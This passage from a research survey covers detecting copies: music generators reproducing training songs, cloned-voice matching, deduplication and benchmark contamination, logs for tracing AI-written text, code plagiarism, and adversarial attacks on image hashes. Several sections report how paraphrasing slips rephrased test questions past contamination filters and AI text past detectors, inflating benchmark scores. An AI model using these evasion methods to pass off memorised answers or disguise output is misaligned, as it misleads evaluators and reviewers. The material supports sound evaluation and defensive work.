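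The researchers confirmed 32 reproductions of training recordings. In 31 of these, the catalogue held a second copy of the recording that the generator had received as input, so the resemblance may have come from the input rather than from memorization. The inputs did not explain the remaining reproduction, which recurred in all eight attempts with the original inputs and in none after the researchers removed the accompanying music. One case in 994 is a minimum, because nobody listened to the parts that no method flagged.

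The same judgements show how well different detectors work:

| Method | Confirmed reproductions found, out of 32 | Other parts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA, Neutune's cover system | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP | 1 | 55 |
| Token test in the style of MusicLM | 1 | 33 |
| Token test in the style of MusicGen | 0 | 4 |

Token tests compare the codes in which a generator stores sound. The developers of MusicLM and MusicGen used these tests to look for memorised music, and the developers of Stable Audio used CLAP, so their failure to find much copying is weak evidence that little occurred. The comparison somewhat favours musicDNA and CLEWS because they, unlike the token tests, helped to choose the parts that the listeners heard. It also includes no case of a composition reproduced with a different sound, as in an AI cover.

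Two studies of the song generator YuE reached different conclusions. *YuE* (2025), by the generator's developers, compared 1,200 generated samples with training songs and found lower similarities than between known covers. It concluded that the model recombines musical patterns rather than memorising whole songs. But Roh and colleagues (2025) got YuE to reproduce songs by giving it their exact lyrics, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026). YuE could closely copy a few songs even if overall similarity is low. The developers also measured similarity with a fairly weak detector, ByteCover2, which scored 0.273 on the benchmark where CLEWS scored 0.628.

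Vohra and colleagues ran a larger lyrics test on another open generator, ACE-Step 1.5. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs and used CLEWS to search for the original of each output. The original ranked in the top ten results for 2.2% of outputs, compared with 0.5% by chance. When the generator's language model also wrote a description of the music and chose a tempo and key, the rate rose to 5.5%, or about 110 songs.

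A high rank can come from a looser resemblance than copying, so these figures are not copying rates. The songs were divided equally among five genres, so a search that recognised only the genre would put the original in the top ten 2.5% of the time. Genre alone could explain the 2.2% but not the 5.5%. Vohra and colleagues suspect that the written description helps the generator recall particular songs, but they could not check which songs were in its training data.

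Court evidence confirms that commercial generators can reproduce songs too. In July 2026 a Munich court held that Suno's generator had memorised six well-known works and reproduced them in response to fairly simple prompts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* describes the court's own musical analysis in the judgment, which is not final. Because the six songs were selected for a lawsuit, they cannot show how often generators reproduce songs.

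### Matching cloned voices

Voice matching works like other embedding searches, except that the registry holds voices instead of songs. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) tested it on 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general-purpose English voice model, about half of the clones of people outside the registry were wrongly matched to an actor in it. At the same threshold, the system missed 32% of the clones that one cloning program made of registered actors. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more clones.

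False matches occur partly because professional voices are similar to one another and each actor performs in many styles. A model trained on voice actors cut false matches to between 1.5% and 10%, depending on the test.

In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025), researchers at Universal Music Group, trained a network on genuine recordings to recognize singers. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where missed and false matches are equally common, was 4.3% on genuine commercial recordings but 19.2% and 30.3% on two collections that included cloned singing. The network did worst on cloning programs whose output often sounded to the researchers little like the intended singer.

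They then added a filter that discards recordings it classifies as fake, which reduced the two rates to 15.6% and 16.8%. These rates apply only to recordings that pass the filter. The filter would discard a clone with obvious flaws but a recognisable voice before the singer-matching step, so the system would not alert the singer to it.

### What record companies have adopted

In September 2025, Universal and Sony Music each announced a partnership with SoundPatrol, which develops "neural fingerprinting", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Sony Music partner with new platform*. SoundPatrol said in its press release that its embeddings can identify the influence of human-made music in fully or partly AI-generated tracks. Its law firm, Foley (2025), said that such embeddings identify covers, remixes and AI derivatives.

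SoundPatrol's published test supports a narrower claim, that its method can often identify altered excerpts of recordings. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) adapted MuQ, a network trained on large amounts of music, and used it to match altered ten-second excerpts against 5,000 tracks. The adapted network ranked the right track first 88% of the time, compared with 49% for an open-source program similar to Shazam. Both handled pitch changes well, but after tempo changes the network succeeded 96% of the time and the Shazam-like program 25%. The network did worst, at 63%, when the researchers removed all but a middle band of frequencies.

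The test's closest case to AI regeneration was Encodec, a neural network that compresses sound and then rebuilds it. SoundPatrol's method identified 96% of the rebuilt excerpts, and the Shazam-like program identified 3%. This is good evidence that a neural fingerprint can still identify a recording after AI processing, but Encodec keeps the original performance, whereas an AI cover replaces it. The test included no AI-made covers, so it gives no detection rate for them. It also gives no false-match rate, because every query came from a track in the registry.

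Other record companies have taken different approaches. Warner Music Group acquired Sureel AI, which works on attribution, as Houghton (2026) reported in *Music Tech News*. Sony researchers are working on ways to identify copyrighted music in AI-generated tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*.

### Independent songs that sound alike

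Cover-detection systems ignore performance details, so they rely on musical material that unrelated songs often share. The seven basic chords of a key allow 7⁴, or 2,401, four-chord loops if chords can repeat. In a registry of a million songs, each built on one loop, over 400 songs would share each loop on average. Songwriters favour a few loops, so the popular ones would have many more.

Kim and colleagues made one of the few measurements of this error. Of the 60 parts that CLEWS flagged, 10 shared only commonplace material with the training recording, such as a stock chord progression, and another 28 shared neither melody nor chords. These proportions depend on the decision to flag the closest 5%, so they do not give a false-match rate for ordinary use.

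Rules for combining segments can make false reports of plagiarism more likely. *MelodySim* (2025) cuts songs into ten-second windows and reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the windows in each song have a similar counterpart in the other. In a three-minute song with 18 separate windows, four matches would be enough, and a chorus built on a common chord progression could produce all four.

Sample packs cause a different error. If two producers license the same guitar loop and use it in their tracks, a recording fingerprint will correctly detect the shared audio, but neither track derives from the other. If one producer has registered the loop as part of a song, the system may credit that producer with the other's work. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

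Traditional tunes raise the same difficulty for compositions. Among the Irish pairs that passed an initial filter, McBride and Fitch's similarity score ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99% of the time. That is a good result for grouping tunes into families, but it doesn't give the false-match rate at a particular threshold. It also doesn't show who copied whom, since two fiddlers may have learned the same reel from different teachers. If one of them registers a recording as an original composition, a cover-detection system that correctly recognises the reel will credit that fiddler whenever the other plays it.

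## Experiments with AI-rewritten text and code

A language model can rewrite an article so thoroughly that hardly any phrase of the original remains, and software that compares wording may then miss the copy. Comparing meaning is more likely to find it, but also links texts that people wrote independently about the same subject. Researchers have measured both errors on exam questions, chatbot output, scientific papers and computer programs.

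### How MinHash and embedding search compare texts

As described earlier, the resemblance of two texts is the share of their word sequences, or shingles, that they have in common. MinHash estimates it from a short fingerprint:

1. A hash function turns each shingle in a text into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest.
2. The software repeats this with other hash functions and stores the list of smallest numbers as the text's fingerprint.
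3. To compare two texts, it counts the positions at which their lists agree.

At each position, every shingle found in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number. The lists agree there only if that shingle occurs in both texts, so the chance of agreement equals the resemblance. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, uses 112 hash functions and treats a resemblance above 0.8 as a duplicate. With 112 functions, the estimate for two texts with a true resemblance of 0.8 is typically off by about 0.04.

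Comparing every pair in a large collection would take too long, so the software splits the 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight and compares only pairs that match on all eight numbers in at least one band. A pair with resemblance s passes this step with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% at a resemblance of 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. *SEDD* (2025) calls this combination the de facto standard for removing duplicates from language models' training data.

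A paraphrase usually scores far below such thresholds. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the AI paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

| Unit compared | In the original | In the paraphrase | Shared | Overlap |
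|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Runs of two words | 6 | 6 | 2 ("Janet's ducks", "16 eggs") | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Runs of three words | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs of five characters | 29 | 34 | 15 | 15/48 = 0.31 |

Changing two words is enough to break every three-word run in the opening sentence. Over the whole problem, which has 52 words in the original, the two versions share five of 95 different three-word runs, including "muffins for her" and "the farmers' market", so their resemblance is 0.05. The multilingual dataset uses five-character runs, which small changes affect less, but the opening sentences would still score only 0.31.

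Embedding search can find such a paraphrase because texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, but choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed rephrased sociology questions. At 0.4, many different algebra questions matched one another. *FOLD* (2026), a system for removing duplicates from growing text collections, treats matching by meaning as a separate task and looks only for shared wording.

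### Rephrased test questions in training data

Developers use benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. A model trained on those questions may score well from memory, so developers search the training data for test questions and delete the matches. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues showed that paraphrases easily get past checks for shared runs of words. They had a language model rephrase each test question, and rephrase it again if the check still caught it. They then trained models on the rephrased questions and tested them on the originals.

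| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | Code Llama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |

GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 67% on HumanEval. Training Llama 2 on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised its score on the English version, to 80.9%. These are extreme cases, because the models trained on the rephrased MMLU questions 16 times, whereas a stray copy in a real training set is one document among billions.

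The researchers also compared ways of finding the rephrased questions, using 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs. The F1 scores for US history, where 1 is perfect, show how unreliable the older methods were:

| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding trained on English | 0.81 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding | 0.11 | 0.99 |
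| Embedding shortlist judged by GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The last method uses embeddings only to pick the training items most similar to each test question, then uses GPT-4 to check whether each item is the same question. Yang and colleagues used it to find rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model had written without being asked to copy the test.

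Filters have improved little since then. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data. They embedded 1% of the data from its first training stage and all of the later data, and a Gemini model judged the closest matches to each test item. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. At least one duplicate turned up for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They then applied standard filters to the duplicates they had found:

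| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with a 13-word check | 0.1% | 0% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters look worse here than they would on raw data, because the Olmo team had already removed many copies and the study counted only those that remained. The 76% figure also depends on the judge's accuracy. In a check against human labels, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce five or six false duplicates per problem. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues also report that the single closest match was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces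 problems, a figure less affected by this error.

Other searches look for similar wording rather than similar meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillions of words for sequences in which some words have been replaced with similar ones, and lists 36 test items that exact search had marked as clean. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the exact questions can leave behind paraphrases, solution fragments, and records of discussions that point to the answer.

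These leftovers can inflate scores on questions the model has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, while accuracy on a related detective-story test stayed at about 28%. This is consistent with the model having learned MuSR's format rather than how to reason, but the evidence is weak because 28% is close to guessing. In a more realistic test, the researchers added four rewritten versions of each question in one half to 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data.

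The effect varies by benchmark. Training on rewritten logic puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic, while training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised scores on HumanEval, which suggests that the model had learned something useful about programming. A contaminated score therefore does not prove that a model lacks the ability. But if a developer reports finding no overlap between the training data and a test of laboratory knowledge, for example, evaluators cannot conclude that the model worked out the answers. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, and Yang and colleagues recommend using questions written after training ended.

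### Searching a log of what a model wrote

A provider can also look for copies of its own model's output. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that the provider store everything its model writes. A teacher with a suspicious essay could then check whether it resembles any of the stored text.

"Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense" tested whether searching a log of AI-written passages could identify paraphrased copies. The researchers trained a separate model, DIPPER, to paraphrase the passages, then searched for the originals in logs of 15 million entries. With the threshold set so that 1% of human-written passages would falsely match an entry, the search detected 97% of paraphrases when the log held book-like text and 80% when it held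 Wikipedia-like text. DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing, detected 70% of GPT-2 output before paraphrasing and 5% after.

The more successful search method was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts the individual words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. With a log of 9,000 answers from three models, it detected 95% of heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, compared with 75% for a search using embeddings. BM25 ignores word order, so it can match words such as "ducks" and "muffins" that remain after a paraphrase, even when every three-word sequence containing them has changed.

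Short texts are hard to match. BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the query had 20 words, and its detection rate levelled off only at about 50 words. The effect of log size is harder to judge. As the log grew from one million entries to 15 million, detection fell by one percentage point for the book-like text and by ten for the Wikipedia-like text. But a service with five million queries a day, which Krishna and colleagues considered a conservative rate, would produce 15 million entries in three days. Nobody outside the large providers has a log big enough to test a year of output.

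Brimhall, Weller and colleagues, in *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, later built a log that outsiders can check. It stores a short hash of each output's embedding, with a cryptographic record that stops the provider from quietly adding or hiding entries. The researchers compared it with a watermark that makes the model favour certain words. The results below are for answers by the model OPT-13B, the hardest of their four settings for the log, again at a 1% false-match rate:

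| Change to the text | Detected by watermark | Detected by log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half the words replaced with synonyms | 61% | 79% |
| Half the words misspelled | 55% | 82% |
| Paraphrased throughout | 66% | 88% |

The log did much worse than the watermark once an editor had cut more than half of the text, because what remained no longer had the same overall meaning. Scale is also a problem. The researchers estimate that a service producing eight million outputs a day would get about 60 candidates per query for each day it searched, or 21,900 for a year, assuming the hashes spread evenly. Answers to popular questions would cluster and produce more.

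Repeated paraphrasing weakens the method further. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection accuracy by 75%, though the text may have lost its original meaning. *SEFD* (2024), which describes a later detector of this kind, also reports that similarity stays high after one paraphrase and falls with each further one. A writer can avoid the log by running an open model on their own computer.

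A log also creates a privacy risk, since even a yes-or-no answer to a search can reveal that someone's private text passed through the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting searches to trusted users such as teachers. Brimhall and colleagues keep prompts and user names hidden until the provider chooses to reveal them.

Finally, a log can attribute human writing to the model. Language models sometimes recite human writing from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and the log would list Lincoln's speech as the model's work. Krishna and colleagues propose searching the training data as well, to catch such cases. That would not help a student who wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to correct the spelling. The log would contain a nearly identical text, and a match could not show who wrote it first.

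### Plagiarism checks on rewritten papers

Commercial plagiarism checkers mostly look for shared wording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports tests of Turnitin, a checker used by universities, on passages from Wikipedia. Turnitin found 99% of the text in unaltered passages. It found 31% after the paraphrasing program SpinBot rewrote them, and 50% or 74% after SpinnerChief did, depending on the settings. If a student rewrites only a few paragraphs of a long thesis, the overall figure can stay below the checker's alarm threshold. For unaltered passages from theses, Turnitin found only 5%, probably because most of the sources were not in its registry.

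AI-written research can repeat an existing idea in new sentences. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) describes an AI-generated proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty that closely matched a published paper. The published paper's authors confirmed the match, which earlier expert reviewers had not noticed. In the study's comparison of detection tools, Turnitin scored 0%.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 6,791 pairs of scientific documents. In 4,777 of these pairs, an AI model had reused content from the source.

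| Method | Reuse detected | Other pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character sequences | 96% | 39% |
| BM25 | 95% | 76% |
| Embedding similarity | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked for a verdict | 100% | almost 100% |
| Description-length gain | 97% | 20% |

The high detection rates partly reflect the mix of pairs. When seven pairs in ten involve reuse, a method can get a good overall score by matching nearly everything, as Llama 3 did. In a real search, almost all pairs are unrelated, so the last column matters more.

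Description-length gain is the researchers' own method. It measures how much easier the suspicious text becomes to predict when a language model has read the possible source:

gain = log p(text given source) − log p(text)

If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.1 without the source and 0.4 with it, the gain for that word is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. The software averages either all the gains or only the largest ones. A rewritten passage can have a high gain without sharing any phrases with its source, because the model can use the source to predict which fact comes next.

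Unlike a similarity score, the gain changes if the two texts swap places, but it does not show which came first. Guo and colleagues state that a shared topic or terminology can also raise it. The method works best on a shortlist. In a test that looked for the sources of 200 AI-written documents among 86,822 papers, an initial search with BM25 and embeddings put about 95% of the sources in its top 100 results. Reordering those results by gain mainly moved the sources closer to the top.

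### Why independent texts often match

Two writers can easily produce the same sentence, unlike two photographers at the same monument, whose pictures will never match pixel for pixel. Language has a limited stock of words, and convention narrows the choice further. For example, there are few natural ways to write that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. One of the items SoftMatcha 2 flagged is about the difference between direct and alternating current, which physics textbooks tend to explain in similar words.

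Short texts match each other most often. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) looked for duplicates among 13,197 prompts that people typed into a chatbot. Exact comparison flagged 5.8% of them, and MinHash with a strict threshold of 0.9 flagged 31.3%. Some of the extra matches probably come from one person reusing a template, but few are likely to come from one user copying another.

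Fixed formats cause longer matches. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions with the same four answer options, from "True, True" to "False, True". The options alone are long enough to trigger a rule based on ten shared words. Quotations have a similar effect. Articles by two reporters who quote the same speech will share whole sentences, even if neither reporter has read the other's article.

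Guo and colleagues measured this problem on pairs of news stories about the same event. They treated every pair as independent, although some reporters may have reused each other's text. BM25 wrongly matched 71% of the 1,600 test pairs, and a method based on shared runs of four words matched 32%. The average description-length gain, the best method on scientific papers, matched 63%, because reading one report of an event makes another easier to predict even when neither copies the other.

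A classifier trained on the pattern of gains across each text reduced false matches to 0.125%, or two pairs in 1,600. The result is promising, but the classifier had trained on 6,400 similar news pairs. The news pairs contained no known reuse, so its positive examples presumably came from scientific papers, and it may partly have learned to tell news from science. A fairer test would include pairs of news stories in which an AI model had rewritten one from the other.

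### Program code

Three standard tools for comparing student programs, Moss, JPlag and Dolos, ignore superficial changes such as renamed variables or different spacing. Moss, from Stanford University, hashes short sequences from each program and compares a selection of the hashes, according to *PasteTrace* (2025). *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes the other two. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of basic elements, such as "loop" or "assignment", and looks for the longest matching stretches. Dolos uses a tree that represents the program's structure.

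*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes "plagiarism laundering" tools that pad and rearrange code until its similarity to the source falls. Newer versions of the plagiarism detector JPlag try to undo such changes before comparing programs. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that developers had mostly tested detectors on code that people had disguised by hand, so those tests provide little evidence of how well detectors handle automated rewriting.

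A language model can also solve the same problem in a different way. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The official solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share little structure. A set of code-comparison methods removed only 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates. When Yang and colleagues had HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C, an embedding made for code reached an F1 score of 0.44, while the GPT-4 judge reached 0.97.

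Looser matching would find more of these rewritten programs, but it would also flag more innocent students. In an introductory course, everyone may have to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and most will write the same three-line loop. Software that matched programs by what they do would match every correct answer. Detecting AI authorship instead is no safer, since *PasteTrace* reports that detectors of AI-written code have a high false-positive rate.

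*On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) repeats advice given to users of Moss that a person must read the code and find that it supports an accusation, regardless of how the match was found. Two students who share a standard loop have probably done nothing wrong, but if they also share an unusual bug and the same misspelled comment, a teacher has reason to question them.

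## Tests with deliberately altered images and the defences against them

In a security test, a researcher deliberately alters a picture to make the matching system miss a match or report a false one. Most of the altered copies described so far were not made to mislead a system. The outcome of a test depends heavily on whether the researcher has the fingerprinting model itself, a similar model, or only the system's output.

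### Tests with full knowledge of the model

In the October 2026 soft-binding benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested deliberately altered copies of 100 product photographs per setting. A tester who knew the model could alter every photograph so that every learned image fingerprint failed to match it. The alteration averaged about one step on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, too little for a viewer to notice. The forgery tests, which tried to match an image to a chosen registry entry, allowed larger changes. A forgery succeeded only if the chosen entry ranked first in the whole registry with a score above the threshold.

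| Method | Registered pictures missed, smallest change | Matches forged, larger change |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 100% | 100% |
| SSCD | 100% | 97% |
| DINOv2-S | 100% | 36% |
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 5% |
| PDQ | 22% | 6%, with twice the change |
| ISCC Image-Code | 81% | 4%, with twice the change |

The two copy detectors that were best at finding ordinary edits were also the easiest to forge matches for. Forging matches was much harder with the older hashes, but they do little to prevent missed matches. PDQ missed 97% of the photographs when the tester could change them four times as much.

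The tests used 100 photographs per setting, so PDQ's true forgery rate could be from 2% to 13%, still far below the rates for the copy detectors. But the attacks were fairly simple, and a more skilled forger might succeed more often against PDQ.

Learned fingerprints for sound and video were equally vulnerable. The tester made CLAP miss all 60 music tracks and made the frame-by-frame embeddings miss all 30 video clips. Every video hash still matched the altered clips, and Chromaprint still recognised every altered track. But those older methods fail after some ordinary edits, such as small changes of pitch or framing, which require no knowledge of the model.

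### Why good copy detectors are easy to steer

A copy detector tolerates compression because its score changes smoothly as the picture changes. For a small alteration, the change in the score is approximately

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the change in colour value i and gᵢ is the score's sensitivity to that value. Compression pushes some terms up and others down, so they mostly cancel. A tester who knows the sensitivities can make every term push the same way. In a picture with a million equally important colour values, coordinated changes of one step move the score about 1,000 times as far as random ones typically do.

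Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute both the robustness and the forgeability of copy detectors to this smoothness. Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv2-S and OpenCLIP also change smoothly, yet forging matches for them proved harder. Thresholds may account for part of the difference, since a forged image must reach a higher similarity score to match under a method like OpenCLIP, which needs a high threshold.

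Forging a perceptual-hash match requires changing many more bits than causing a missed match. Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 bits, so at the recommended limit of 30, a forger must flip about 98 of those bits without changing the rest. To cause a missed match, an attacker can flip any set of slightly more than 30 bits.

### Tests with a similar model or only the system's answers

The benchmark also simulated a tester without access to the target model. Kazempourradi and colleagues designed alterations to mislead DINOv2-S, SSCD and OpenCLIP together, then tried them on every method. As expected, SSCD and all versions of DINOv2 missed the altered pictures, because the tester had used those models or close relatives. The ISC21 winner, which was not used in the design, missed only 10%, and PDQ missed none. The ISCC code missed about half, probably because its border-trimming step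 is unstable on photographs with white backgrounds.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight learned hashes with a tester who saw only the system's outputs and could make at most 1,500 queries per picture. On average, the tester caused a missed match in 21% of cases. SSCD was the most vulnerable, at 73%, while two hashes designed to resist such attacks never failed. Even the smallest alterations changed each colour value by about 11 steps on average, ten times the smallest in the benchmark, and the largest badly degraded the pictures.

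An earlier study, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), concluded that hashes in use resist attacks based only on the system's answers when the tester faces realistic limits on distortion and the number of questions. The results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with this, because their tester could degrade the picture considerably and learned the exact distance between the two hashes after every question. An uploader usually learns only whether the platform accepted the file.

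### Adversarial training

One defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter pictures to fool the model during training and teach it to give each altered picture the same fingerprint as the original. *DINOHash* applies this method to DINOv2 to produce a 96-bit hash for tracing AI-generated images. When Sun and colleagues allowed large alterations, a tester with full knowledge of the system still caused a missed match every time.

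DINOHash also found only 24% of ordinary edited copies in the October 2026 benchmark, compared with 52% for a 256-bit code made from DINOv2-S without adversarial training. DINOHash's shorter code may explain some of that gap, so the gap does not measure how much adversarial training reduces detection. A more basic weakness is that adversarial training prepares a model only for the attacks its engineers tried.

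### CertPHash and guaranteed matches

A certified guarantee covers every alteration up to a stated size, including untested ones. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the output of PhotoDNA or PDQ in a way that allows such guarantees. Their software calculates how much a fingerprint could change by passing ranges of values, instead of single values, through the network.

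A small example in the paper has three layers that multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4, with negative results replaced by zero between layers. If the input lies between −1 and 2, the first layer gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The next layer gives 0 to 12, and the last gives 0 to 48. If every fingerprint in the final range is close enough to the original's, no permitted alteration can cause a missed match. Training penalises wide ranges as well as wrong fingerprints.

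The main test ran networks that imitated PhotoDNA on 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the share of photographs guaranteed to match when every colour value may change by up to the stated number of steps.

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.96% | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
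| CertPHash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low percentage means that the proof failed, not that an attack would succeed. Yang and colleagues ran real attacks with changes larger than the certified size. These attacks caused missed matches for 89% of photographs with the ordinary network, 69% with the adversarially trained one and 1% with CertPHash.

The guarantee against forged matches is much narrower. It covers 95% of a set of small images of handwritten digits, and only collisions among those images. The calculation was too demanding for the larger network used on photographs. In real attacks on photographs, CertPHash reduced the success rate of forgeries from 90% to 19%, and adversarial training reduced it to 22%.

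CertPHash took about five times as long to train as the ordinary network, but runs just as fast once trained. Yang and colleagues also shrank all the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards detail that could distinguish similar works.

### The cost of CertPHash in false matches

On ordinary edits, CertPHash had a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. ROC-AUC is the chance that a true copy is closer to its source than an unrelated picture is. A system with a high ROC-AUC could still produce too many false matches for a registry of millions of images.

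For PDQ, Yang and colleagues counted two images as a match if their hashes differed by up to 90 bits, three times the recommended limit. Even if all 256 bits were random and independent, about one unrelated pair in a million would be that close, and a search of a registry of ten million entries would return about 12 false matches.

Later tests found a more serious problem with CertPHash. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured how evenly each bit of a hash divides a collection of pictures, on a scale where 1 means half zeros and half ones. Ordinary PDQ scored 1.00, while two PDQ versions of CertPHash scored 0.50 and 0.43. If every bit scored 0.43, two unrelated pictures would differ in only about 41 of 256 bits.

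Sun and colleagues counted two images as a match if their hashes differed by no more than 20%, or 51 bits. At that limit, the PDQ version of CertPHash matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs, and the PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of them. At the PhotoDNA version's rate, one upload checked against a registry of ten million images would produce about 590,000 false matches. Yang and colleagues had certified the PDQ version only on handwritten digits, so photographs may have been particularly hard for it. Even so, a guarantee against missed matches has little value without a measured false-match rate, because a system can meet the guarantee by matching every image.

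### RD-PHash and the weakest bits

Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of the weakness in PDQ and pHash, which turn the strengths of wave patterns in a picture into bits by comparing them with a cut-off. A few broad patterns hold most of the picture's content, and their strengths are far from the cut-off. Most of the other patterns have strengths close to it, so a slight alteration can flip their bits.

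RD-PHash mixes the pattern strengths before turning them into bits, using a fixed set of random weights that leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 10 and 1, and the cut-off is 0. Replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives about 7.8 and 6.4. The smaller margin rises from 1 to 6.4, while the larger falls only from 10 to 7.8. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code and no training.

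The researchers tested RD-PHash on 400 pictures, half of them AI-generated and half from the photograph collections COCO and ImageNet. For the same amount of alteration, it had up to 71% fewer flipped bits than the ordinary hashes and CertPHash. It also did better than all of them on cropped and rotated copies. But a heavily altered copy could still go unmatched. Under PDQ's limit of 30 flipped bits, a 71% reduction would bring a copy with 100 flipped bits down to 29, which is a match, but would bring one with 150 down only to about 44, which is not.

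The PDQ version's bits were perfectly balanced across 1,000 pictures, which suggests that it avoids CertPHash's problem with false matches. This evidence is indirect, because balanced bits can still depend on each other, as NeuralHash's do on faces. Jiang and colleagues did not test forged matches and offer no certified guarantee. A platform that adopted RD-PHash would have to recompute every hash in its registry from the original pictures, which companies that share only hashes do not have.

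### DualShield and protection without retraining

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield, which leaves the existing fingerprint model unchanged. Before publishing a picture, the owner makes small changes to it that move it away from the matching boundary. When somebody later uploads a possible copy, the software adds random noise to both pictures, compares them thousands of times and takes the majority decision.

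Agreement among these noisy comparisons also yields a guarantee. If the true probability of a match is at least p, no alteration of the upload smaller than R can reverse the decision:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise (0.1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1), and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 5,000 comparisons match, p is at least 99.86% at the chosen confidence level, so R is about 0.1 × 2.99 = 0.299.

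Seven of the eight hashes reached an average R of 0.299, the highest value that 5,000 comparisons can certify. One of the seven was the PDQ version of CertPHash, which matches everything. In the 512 by 512 pixel test pictures, this R allows an average change of about 0.09 steps per colour value. The smallest alteration in the October 2026 benchmark was about 13 times larger.

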